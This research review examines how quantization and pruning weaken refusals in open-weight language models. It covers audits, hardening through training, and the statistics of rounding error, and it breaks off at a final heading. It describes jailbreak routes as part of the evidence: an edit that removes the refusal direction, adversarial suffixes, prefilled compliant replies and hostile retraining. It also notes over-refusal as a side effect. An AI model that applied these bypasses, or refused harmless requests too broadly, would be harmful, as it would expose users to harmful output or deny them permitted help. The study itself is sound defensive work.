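# Training Language Models So That Their Safety Survives Later Compression

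## What is compression, and what would it mean to harden a model against it?

A large language model computes its answers using billions of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text. Compression makes a trained model smaller or faster, usually so it can run on cheaper hardware. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole neurons. Both methods change the model slightly, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

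Those refusals come from training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which makes it an aligned model. If they also publish the weights for anyone to download, change and redistribute, it is an open-weight model, and other people then do most of the compression. Hardening is training the developer does before release so that the model's safety behaviour survives later changes without needing repair.

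### Who compresses the model

*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of three parties. A developer such as Meta, Google or Alibaba releases an aligned model. An application provider with limited memory and computing power builds a product on the model and modifies it to need less of both. Users then send it requests, a few of which the model ought to refuse. Often a fourth party, the converter, compresses the model and uploads the result for others. For instance, the experiments in *GSQ* (2026) start from compressed copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that one such converter, Unsloth, had put online.

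Many such copies exist. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, counted 177,691 GGUF models on the hosting site Hugging Face in May 2026. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. According to Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, the formats inside those files came from community code contributions and informal benchmarks, and a user has to pick from a dozen or more. The method, bit width, settings and software together make up a compression pipeline, and the model's developer chooses none of them. The developer can publish its own compressed versions, but other people can still make theirs.

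The developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its hosted model GPT-4o had made it too flattering, it restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded over three million times a month and could not be recalled.

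The converter could in principle test the compressed model and retrain its refusals. Zhang and colleagues think this unrealistic for most providers, who lack the safety data, the computing power and the expertise. The usual quality checks would not reveal a problem either. Kurt's comparison of 13 formats, more careful than most, covers mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness, and leaves out refusal. Developers report little on their side: among ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, Casper and colleagues found one, gpt-oss, whose developer had published tests of how safety holds up when others modify the weights, and those tests concerned further training, not compression. (Silence in a technical report does not prove that nobody ran a test.)

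### Rounding a weight

Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and passes on the result. The numbers that flow through the layers are called activations. The weights stay the same once training ends, but the model computes new activations for every text it reads.

Developers typically release weights in 16-bit precision. Kurt measured the eight billion weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at about 15 GiB in that precision, and the most compact 3-bit format in the comparison was 77% smaller.

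To quantize a group of weights, a program picks a step and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of it. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, set the step for *N* bits at the largest absolute value in the group divided by 2^(*N*−1) − 1. With four bits the divisor is 7. If the largest weight is 0.14, the step is 0.02, and the file needs to hold only that step and a small whole number for each weight:

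| Original weight | Divided by the step | Stored integer | Weight after rounding | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.053 | 2.65 | 3 | 0.06 | +0.007 |
| −0.031 | −1.55 | −2 | −0.04 | −0.009 |
| 0.008 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.008 |

The rounding error is the quantized weight minus the original, and here it is at most half a step, or 0.01. With eight bits, the same group would have a step of about 0.0011, and 0.053 would move by less than 0.0001. If the group also held a single outlier of 0.70, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.1, and 0.053 would round to 0.1. Most formats therefore give each small block of weights its own step.

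The rounding error also depends on small conventions. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides by 2^(*N*−1), which is 8 for four bits. The step is then 0.0175 and 0.053 rounds to 0.0525, an error less than a tenth as large and in the opposite direction. Both are reasonable ways to store the same weight in four bits, so a developer who knows the bit width still doesn't know the errors.

In the standard approximation, which Kurt gives, a rounding error away from the ends of the grid behaves like a number drawn uniformly between minus half a step and plus half a step, with variance Δ²/12 for a step Δ. Each extra bit roughly halves the step and so cuts the variance to about a quarter. The approximation describes many errors taken together, although each individual error is fully determined by the weight and the quantization settings.

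### Quantization formats and pruning methods

Plain rounding, or round-to-nearest, rounds each weight separately, as the table shows. GPTQ, introduced by Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues in 2022, rounds a layer's weights in turn. After each one, it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to cancel the effect on the layer's output, which it measures on sample text. A weight may therefore end up more than half a step from its original value. AWQ, from Lin and colleagues, finds the weights that multiply the largest activations, scales them up before rounding, and scales the activations down to match, so that rounding disturbs those weights less.

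The GGUF type Q4_0 rounds weights to 4 bits in blocks of 32, with one step size per block. Q4_K_M groups weights into super-blocks of 256, gives each smaller block within them its own step size, and compresses the step sizes too. According to Kurt, it averages about 4.5 bits per weight.

All of these are weight-only formats. Others also round the activations, and their labels give both bit widths. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, W8A8 means 8 bits for each, and W4A4 means 4 bits for each. Activations are harder to round because a few are about 100 times larger than most, as Xiao and colleagues observed, and these outliers force a larger rounding step for the rest. The error also depends on the prompt. A model that tolerates small changes to its weights may not tolerate W4A4.

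Pruning methods differ mainly in how they choose which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest. Wanda, proposed in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input activation, then removes the lowest-scoring weights among those that feed each output. Suppose one weight is 0.053 and its input activations are around 10, while another is 0.14 and its input activations are around 0.1. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, although it contributes about 0.53 to the output and the second only about 0.014. Wanda would remove the second. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) estimates how much error removing each weight would cause in the layer's output, removes the weights that would cause the least, and adjusts the others to compensate.

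The choice of pruning method has a large effect on ordinary ability. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from Llama-2 7B and measured its average accuracy on seven tasks, which fell from 59.7% to 51.1% with magnitude pruning and to 56.2% with either Wanda or SparseGPT. Wanda and SparseGPT both need calibration text to estimate activations, and this comparison used 128 passages from a general web corpus rather than conversations in which a model refuses requests. Pruning also changes individual weights more than rounding does. Deleting the 0.053 in the example changes it by more than seven times its 4-bit rounding error.

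### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest safety training is supervised. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to make that refusal more probable. Preference optimization adds a contrast, a preferred reply and a rejected reply to the same prompt. A widely used version is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

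$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

*x* is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model as it was when this stage began. *g*(*y*) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable training has made a reply. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and 𝔼 is the average over the training examples. In safety training, *x* is a harmful request, $y_w$ a refusal and $y_l$ a harmful answer.

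The refusal margin is the gap between the two log-probabilities:

$$m(x) = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

A margin of 3 means that the model gives the refusal about 20 times the probability of the harmful answer. This compares only two specific texts, but a model can refuse or comply in many different wordings, so the margin is an imperfect proxy for the model's behaviour.

The DPO loss on one example can be written as −log σ(β[m_θ(x) − m_ref(x)]), where m_θ and m_ref are the margins of the trained and the reference model. Training therefore widens the margin beyond its starting value, but the gradient weakens as the margin grows. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each example is scaled by a factor that starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used, this factor falls to about 0.27 when the margin has grown by 10 and below 0.01 when it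 has grown by 50. No term in the loss depends on how the margin changes if the model's weights are later altered.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a "refusal direction" for each of 13 chat models by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Erasing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request for the health benefits of yoga.

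Later work suggests that "the refusal direction" is a convenient simplification of a more complicated mechanism. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 sets of prompts and found them distinct, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet pushing activations along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarizes similar findings, including that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) has suppressed the refusal.

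A model's safety ultimately depends on its behaviour, which is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, to which the model gives a harmful answer. The rate depends on who or what judges the answers. Early studies searched replies for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I can't", but Zhang and colleagues point out that this method counts a reply of "####" as a successful attack. They used a classifier trained to recognize harmful content, found that it also made mistakes on elaborate jailbreaks, and retrained it with 120 examples they had labelled by hand.

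### Two ways to harden

For a small change ε to the weights *w*, the new margin is approximately the old one plus a correction:

$$m(w + \varepsilon) \approx m(w) + \nabla m(w) \cdot \varepsilon$$

The gradient ∇m measures how fast the margin changes with each weight. Compression turns a refusal into compliance, roughly, when the correction is negative and larger in magnitude than the margin. Suppose the margin on some prompt is 4 and a pipeline lowers it by 5, so the refusal is lost. The developer could have prevented this by widening the margin beforehand, say to 8, or by making it less sensitive, so that the same pipeline lowered it by only 2.5.

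The two can work against each other. If training simply scales up the difference between refusing and complying, the gradient grows along with the margin and the model is no sturdier than before. The ratio of margin to sensitivity is what counts, and a large margin on the uncompressed model says little alone. (For the larger changes that pruning makes, the approximation itself becomes doubtful.)

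Widening may also increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, if it pushes the model hard towards refusal. When Joad and colleagues strengthened any of their refusal directions, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. They steered activations rather than training the model, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a reason to measure over-refusal whenever someone claims to have strengthened refusals.

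### The honest converter and the attacker

Someone who compresses a model in good faith wants the smaller model to behave like the original, so any damage to refusals is a side effect. An attacker looks for whatever change removes refusals most effectively. Arditi and colleagues demonstrated one such change, an edit to the weights that prevents the model from ever producing the refusal direction. The edit required no further training, and it raised the attack success rate of Alibaba's Qwen 7B from 7% to 79% on a standard set of 159 harmful requests. An attacker can also retrain the model on harmful examples, and Casper and colleagues argue that enough of this training can undo any model's safeguards.

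Hardening a model against an honest converter is therefore a more modest aim than hardening it against hostile retraining. A model might stay safe in every common GGUF format and still lose its safety training after an afternoon of hostile retraining. Resistance to retraining doesn't guarantee resistance to compression either, because the defence may never have been exposed to rounding errors. Casper and colleagues report that safety measures which look robust to one kind of modification can fail against another, and that researchers had not yet studied pruning and quantization adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training.

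### What hardening has to show

Hardening succeeds if the model still refuses harmful requests after compression that wasn't used in its training, without any repair afterwards. It must also not make the model less useful or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The test should include compression methods that weren't used in training, because people who convert a released model will use many different pipelines. A developer who both trains against and tests on 4-bit plain rounding learns about only one of them. The test should also measure usefulness, because a model can appear safe only because compression has ruined it. When Zhang and colleagues set 90% of the activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero, its attack success rate was 0.02%, below the intact model's 0.19%, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8 to 206.

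Most hardening methods involve extra safety training, which may help by itself. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same safety data with ordinary DPO, leaving out the noise meant to harden the model. It also helps to know the attack success rate both before and after compression. Users are exposed to the rate after compression, but only the increase shows whether the model withstood compression or merely started with a lower rate.

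Finally, the test requires actually compressing the model. Experimenters often add random noise to the weights instead, because it is easier than running a dozen compression pipelines, or use deliberate attacks, because they are more severe. Passing either test doesn't show how the model will behave once it is compressed to a format such as Q4_K_M.

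## How much safety do aligned models lose when they are compressed?

To audit a compressed model, a researcher sends the same harmful requests to the original and the compressed copy, has a judge (usually another language model) label every reply, and compares the results. By late 2026 several groups had done this for ordinary models that nobody had hardened. Some found that quantization almost never affects safety, while others found copies that had lost most of their refusals.

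### Quantized models

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, report the most reassuring results. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16-bit precision, as 8-bit GPTQ copies and as 4-bit AWQ copies. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies. For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy had the same attack success rate as the original or a lower one. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest refusals before compression. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

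Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much worse results for six models with one to eight billion weights. The paper tested six GGUF formats from 8 bits down to 2, plus 11 copies in 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ, with Google's Gemma 3 12B as the main judge. The refusal rate changed by 56.8 percentage points in the worst AWQ copy and 51.4 in the worst GPTQ copy. It changed by no more than 2.7 points in any Q4_K_M copy, although all three formats store weights in roughly four bits.

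*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these audits by number of compressed copies, with 66 quantized copies of four models made using six methods. It includes a new set of 1,067 difficult safety questions, for which people labelled 4,268 answers. No method was consistently the safest. In an earlier round of the same work, the QUIK method at 4 bits kept Llama-3.1-8B safest but did worst on Mistral-7B, whereas AWQ did best on Mistral and clearly weakened Llama's safety. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by recommending one quantizer to everybody.

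### Pruned models

Pruning has a worse reputation than quantization, but the early evidence was mixed. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) recount in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* that Hong and colleagues reported in 2024 that quantized models stayed more trustworthy than pruned ones. Hasan and colleagues found in the same year that moderate pruning can increase refusal.

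Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights from Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B and sent them 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase. They sent the requests plain, then with an adversarial suffix (a string of text appended to get around refusals), and then with manipulated sampling. The attack success rates were:

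| Model | Plain request, no turn markers | With adversarial suffix | With turn markers, manipulated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 16% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Llama-2, magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2, Wanda | 17% | 24% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3, original | 1% | 1% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda | 4% | 13% | 11.2% |

Pruning Llama-2 with Wanda raised the rate from 9% to 24% when requests included a suffix, but only from 16% to 17% for plain requests. Testing only plain requests would therefore miss the larger increase.

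The last column shows the effect of prompt format. Chat models receive their input with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, and the plain requests left these out. With the markers, the magnitude-pruned Llama-2 gave in to about 1% of attacks, even with manipulated sampling, so the 60% figure applies only when the model is used in the wrong format. That figure may also be too high because the keyword judge counts gibberish as a successful attack. The Llama-3 tests left out magnitude pruning because it had ruined the model's general ability.

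They suggest that pruning and quantization differ because quantization left the refusal direction at the same layer and prompt position, whereas pruning usually shifted it. This doesn't explain all of their data. Wanda pruning left the location unchanged in Llama-3, yet the success rate of suffix attacks on that model rose from 1% to 13%.

The amount of pruning also affects how much safety a model loses. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), which covers small models for phones and similar devices, magnitude pruning of 20% of the weights reduced Gemma-2-2B's safety by at most 2%. Other small models lost their refusals much faster under the same pruning.

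### Why the audits disagree

The measured loss depends partly on which models the researchers chose. A model that only narrowly favors refusing needs less of a change to start complying, which fits what Prasad and Pal saw in SmolLM3-3B. Small models seem especially vulnerable. Kadadekar found the largest losses in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the set. Size may even matter more than compression. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), a study of random changes to prompts, going from the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2 to the 0.5-billion-weight version reduced safety by 23.2% on average, while storing Llama 3 in 4-bit weights reduced it by 10.5%.

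The particular conversion also matters. Prasad and Pal tested 4-bit AWQ, as did Kadadekar, and they reached opposite conclusions. Some converted files are broken. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety, and Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, excluded a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B because the conversion had failed so badly. Audits that keep broken files will report different averages from audits that drop them, and either choice is defensible, since people do download broken files. Even among working copies at the same bit width, Kaya found that the direction of the change in safety depended on the specific rounding error.

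The measured loss of safety also depends on how replies are judged. On Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, Kadadekar's keyword search and the Gemma judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the replies and matched Gemma on 89.9%, but agreement between models doesn't establish that either is right. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand and estimated that 38.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies were harmful in a test where the model judge had found 21.1%. Many of the disputed replies began with something like a refusal, then started to comply at about the point where they hit the length limit. The model judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Switching from the model judge to Kaya's labels raised the measured effect of 4-bit quantization from 6.2 points to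 19.4, although the second figure has a wide interval, from 6 to 33.

The prompts may be the largest source of disagreement. Kaya tested three models of three to four billion weights in two ways. In one, the experimenter wrote the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant reply and let the model carry on. In the other, the model received a jailbreak prompt and began its own reply. The 4-bit copies differed from the originals as follows, in percentage points of harmful or compliant replies:

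| Model | Jailbreak, model begins | Reply already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Which of the two models looks damaged depends on the test. Llama-3.2-3B is also among the models with heavy losses in Kadadekar's study, where its GPTQ and AWQ copies lost 21 to 23 points of refusal. The two studies used different quantizers, prompts and judges on that model, so both results can be correct.

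Users who run a model on their own device control the whole chat format, so they can write the opening of its reply, which is a safety hazard. According to Kaya, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GGUF copies of models by starting the models' replies with compliant text. They found that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

Prompt sets also differ in language. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim (2026) tested models on a set of harmful instructions in English, Korean and Arabic, and reports that quantization damages safety most outside English. An audit in English alone can therefore miss part of the loss.

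Finally, some of the disagreement is chance. Kaya made 8-bit copies whose predictions on ordinary text were almost identical to the originals', yet the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The labels changed in both directions, and the overall rate stayed the same. Many replies are close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a tiny change to the model can alter an early word and with it the rest of the reply. A few prompts on which a compressed model misbehaves are therefore weak evidence that compression made it less safe, because almost any small change to the model would produce similar failures.

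Sampling adds more variation. At temperature 1.0, Prasad and Pal's measure of how often a model's decision flips reached 53% for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate had barely changed. They found that quantizing a model and raising its temperature together generally did about as much harm as the separate effects would suggest, or less. In one example from *Q-resafe* (2025), lowering the temperature of Llama-2 7B from its default of 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into a harmful answer without any change to the weights.

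### Why perplexity and accuracy miss the loss

Kadadekar tested directly whether a check of a copy's quality can stand in for a safety test. One of the quality measures was BERTScore, which rates how close a model's text comes in meaning to a reference text. Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if quality stayed within two points of the original, or improved, while refusal fell by at least ten points. Nine of the 45 quantized copies met that definition, seven of them among the 11 in AWQ or GPTQ. Some examples, in percentage points:

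| Copy | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

(These refusal figures come from Kadadekar's direct score and not from the Gemma judge, which is how one of them can exceed 57 points.)

The Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B rows are the clearest examples, since refusal fell by 16 to 23 points even though quality hardly changed.

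A rule that predicts refusal from a drop in quality could fit one model and be wrong for another. Kadadekar looked for such a rule across 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to how much safety a model loses under compression. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou studied the key–value cache, where a model stores activations from earlier text to avoid recomputing them. Rounding the cache, which leaves the weights unchanged, removed 15.2% of refusals in Mistral-7B while raising perplexity by only 3%. Across 11 models of up to 72 billion weights, the bit width at which refusals began to collapse varied by four bits between model families.

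In Kaya's results, a larger loss of likelihood did not mean a larger change in safety. Kaya measured how much less probability each compressed copy assigned to the original model's own harmless replies, in log-probability per token. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B lost 0.138 with no significant change in safety behaviour, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.038 but complied with jailbreaks 10 percentage points less often. Among the Qwen2.5-3B formats, MXFP4 lost the most likelihood but did not change the rate of harmful replies, while the default 4-bit format lost about half as much and raised it.

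Perplexity is an average over a large amount of ordinary text, so a change too small to show up in it can still make a model answer a prompt that it previously refused by a narrow margin.

A safety benchmark can fail to detect that a model has lost its refusals. SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safe conduct. When Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to Llama-3.1-8B and to a copy with its refusals deliberately removed, the scores did not distinguish the two. Their own open-ended questions separated them easily. SafetyBench measures whether a model knows which answer is safe, but a model can know that and still write the harmful reply.

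Measuring the refusal direction inside the model did not reveal the damage either. In every quantized copy that Kadadekar examined, including those that had stopped refusing, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's. The wording of refusals was more informative. Refusals from the damaged copies no longer opened with the same few stock phrases, and a score that Kadadekar built from this drift flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, though Kadadekar had tuned it on those same models.

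### From 8 bits down to 2

The GGUF formats allow the cleanest comparison across bit widths, because Kadadekar made them from the same models with the same software. The number after the Q in a format's name is roughly the bits per weight. "Rejected" copies failed Kadadekar's full set of safety and judge checks.

| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal (points) | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
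| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |

Models usually lose little safety when compressed to 8 bits. Kaya's three 8-bit copies shifted by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points when the experimenter wrote the start of the reply, all consistent with no change. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* also found that safety held up with both weights and activations at 8 bits.

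At 4 bits, the effect on safety depends on the model and on how it is converted. Kadadekar reported AWQ copies that collapsed, and SmolLM3-3B's attack success rate doubled, but most of Prasad and Pal's models were no worse than before compression.

Safety losses become common at 2 and 3 bits, but they still vary by model and compression method. Kharinaev and colleagues found that at 2 bits, Llama-3.1-8B declined markedly on the multiple-choice test, while Mistral-7B declined only mildly. AQLM, which rounds groups of weights together, preserved safety better at 2 bits than the competing method QuIP#.

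A developer could easily mistake the shift towards refusal in Llama-3.2-3B for an improvement. Its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, down from 45.0%. But when Kaya tried harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, the copy refused more of those too. It had become more likely to refuse in general, and no better at recognizing harmful requests.

Most of this evidence comes from models with eight billion weights or fewer, and Kadadekar warns against extending the results to models of 13 or 70 billion. Among the smaller models, how well a hardening method appears to work depends largely on the test case. Nearly any method will appear to protect an 8-bit copy of a strongly aligned model, because such a copy loses almost no refusals even without hardening. A better test uses copies where the unhardened model demonstrably fails, such as a 2-bit build of a small model or a 4-bit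 build of one with weak refusals, and includes disguised requests as well as plain ones.

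## Is compression error like random noise or like a worst-case change to the weights?

Two copies of a model compressed to the same bit width can differ widely in how well they preserve its refusals. To make refusals survive compression, a developer has to decide what kind of weight change to train against. Rounding does not depend on how a weight affects refusals, so its errors might act like random noise. But an error of the same overall size chosen to weaken refusals could do far more damage.

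### Two errors of the same length

With a curvature term added to the earlier approximation, a small error *e* in the weights *w* changes the refusal margin to

$$m(w+e) \approx m(w) + g\cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top}He$$

*g* is the gradient, the margin's sensitivity to each weight, and *H* describes how those sensitivities change as the weights move. The curvature term matters little when errors are tiny but becomes more important as they grow.

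Suppose a model has four weights, each with a sensitivity of 1, and rounding changes each weight by 0.01. If all four errors lower the margin, it falls by 0.04. If each error is randomly up or down, they partly cancel, and the margin typically moves by 0.02.

The same cancellation happens in a real model, on a much larger scale. The length of the error, |*e*|, is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The worst error of a given length points exactly against the gradient and lowers the margin by |*g*||*e*|. A random error spreads its squared length about evenly over *d* perpendicular directions, where *d* is the number of weights. Only one of those directions is the gradient's, so a random error typically moves the margin by about |*g*||*e*|/√*d*. The worst case is twice the typical one with four weights, and about 55,000 times the typical one with 3 billion. Even a random error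 with ten times the typical effect, which would practically never happen, would do less than 0.02% of the worst-case damage.

(The approximation fails long before a margin moves that far. The ratio is more useful the other way round: a chosen error can do the same harm as a random one while being tens of thousands of times shorter.)

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, but errors within that limit can still do a lot of harm. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, a study of bias in compressed models, notes that the worst combination of these errors shifts a margin by half a step times the sum of the absolute values of its sensitivities to the weights. If the sensitivities are about equal in size, that is roughly 95,000 times the typical shift for a model with 3 billion weights. An ordinary quantizer does not search for this combination.

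Reversing an error's sign reverses the gradient term *g*·*e* but leaves the curvature term unchanged, so the curvature effects of random errors don't cancel. If the margin curves downward in most directions, zero-mean noise still lowers it on average. Comparing the effects of an error and its negative can therefore separate the two terms, at least roughly.

### How often noise would flip a refusal

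If the error acts like noise, the shift *g*·*e* is a sum of a great many small, unrelated terms, so it approximately follows a bell curve centred on zero. Call its standard deviation *s*. A refusal with margin *m* turns into compliance when the shift is below −*m*, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-m/s)$$

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *z*. A refusal with a margin of 2*s* flips 2.3% of the time, and one with a margin of 4*s* flips 0.003% of the time. Ferrara derives the same formula and adds that removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step, and therefore *s*. The table applies this to four refusals.

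| Margin, in units of *s* at 4 bits | Flips at 4 bits | Flips at 3 bits | Flips at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 8 | almost never | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Each row has the same values as the one above it, shifted by one bit. Doubling a refusal's margin without making the refusal more sensitive therefore lets it survive one more bit of compression. The steep fall down each column would also explain why safety can appear intact at 4 bits and collapse at 2, as Kadadekar found in GGUF files.

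How many refusals a model loses depends on how many of its prompts have margins near zero. Ferrara measured refusal of plainly harmful requests in Qwen3.6-27B and found 97.9% at 16 bits and 98.4% in a copy averaging 2.8 bits per weight, as expected if the margins are wide. The formula also predicts that a behaviour with narrow margins should get steadily worse as the number of bits falls. Ferrara's candidate for such a behaviour was stereotyping in open-ended answers, which training never targeted directly. One judge model's ratings showed it rising with compression, but an independent judge's ratings stayed near one answer in four at every bit width, with no clear trend. The evidence therefore supports the formula for robust behaviours but is inconclusive for fragile ones.

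The spread of margins affects how suddenly refusals fail. Xu and colleagues, who use a similar formula for rounding in the key–value cache, argue that if a single layer decides whether a model refuses, all its refusals will have similar margins. Those refusals would then fail almost together once the noise reached that common margin. If several layers contribute, the margins differ more and refusals fail more gradually.

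Noise also flips decisions in both directions, so many individual answers can change while the overall rate stays the same. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, studied 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the aggregate score. The switches occurred mostly where the model was uncertain.

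### Evidence from decisions other than refusal

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) ran the most thorough test of the formula in *The Vulnerability Window*, using reward models, which score replies so that a developer can tell which of two is better. The gap between the two scores corresponds to the refusal margin. They measured *s* on half of a benchmark's comparisons and predicted the flips on the other half. In all 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit quantizer, the formula predicted more flips than occurred, typically by 20% to 45%. At least 89% of the flips in each combination had margins below 2*s*. In one family, the share of comparisons inside that band fell from 24.9% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% for one with 8 billion. This gives one reason small models are fragile, since they make more of their decisions by narrow margins.

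The formula did worse for general language models that judged by answering "A" or "B", predicting too few flips in two of six cases. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B with plain 4-bit rounding, it predicted 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%. The gap arose because comparisons with margins of three to five times *s* flipped, which noise should almost never cause. These judges are probably the closer comparison for a chat model that refuses, since it also picks its words from token probabilities.

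Near-ties behave as the noise model predicts. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, a 2026 paper on models that fill in several words at once, measured how often rounding weights and activations to 4 bits changed the chosen token. Where the original model's margin was below 0.1, the choice changed 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to the rate of a coin toss.

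*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) makes the widest comparison, using 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, three kinds of pruning, removal of whole layers, and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise added to the weights. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio counted how often the most probable next word changed. When the two most probable words were close, compression reduced the margin between them 50.4% of the time in the median copy. For a given overall change in the model's predictions, the compression methods moved margins 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as Gaussian noise did.

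Felicio matched the copies by how far their predictions had moved, though, so the comparison doesn't show that rounding and noise do equal damage when they change the weights by the same amount. The text was also limited to mathematics, exam questions, encyclopedia articles and code. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions, using noise with the same power as the 4-bit rounding error. A model with 1.7 billion weights scored 61.8% after rounding and 50.0% with noise. A model with 0.6 billion weights scored 3.4 points worse after rounding than with one draw of noise, but two draws of noise differed by about five points. A single draw of noise could therefore overestimate or underestimate the damage from rounding.

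### The safety basin and the first matched comparisons

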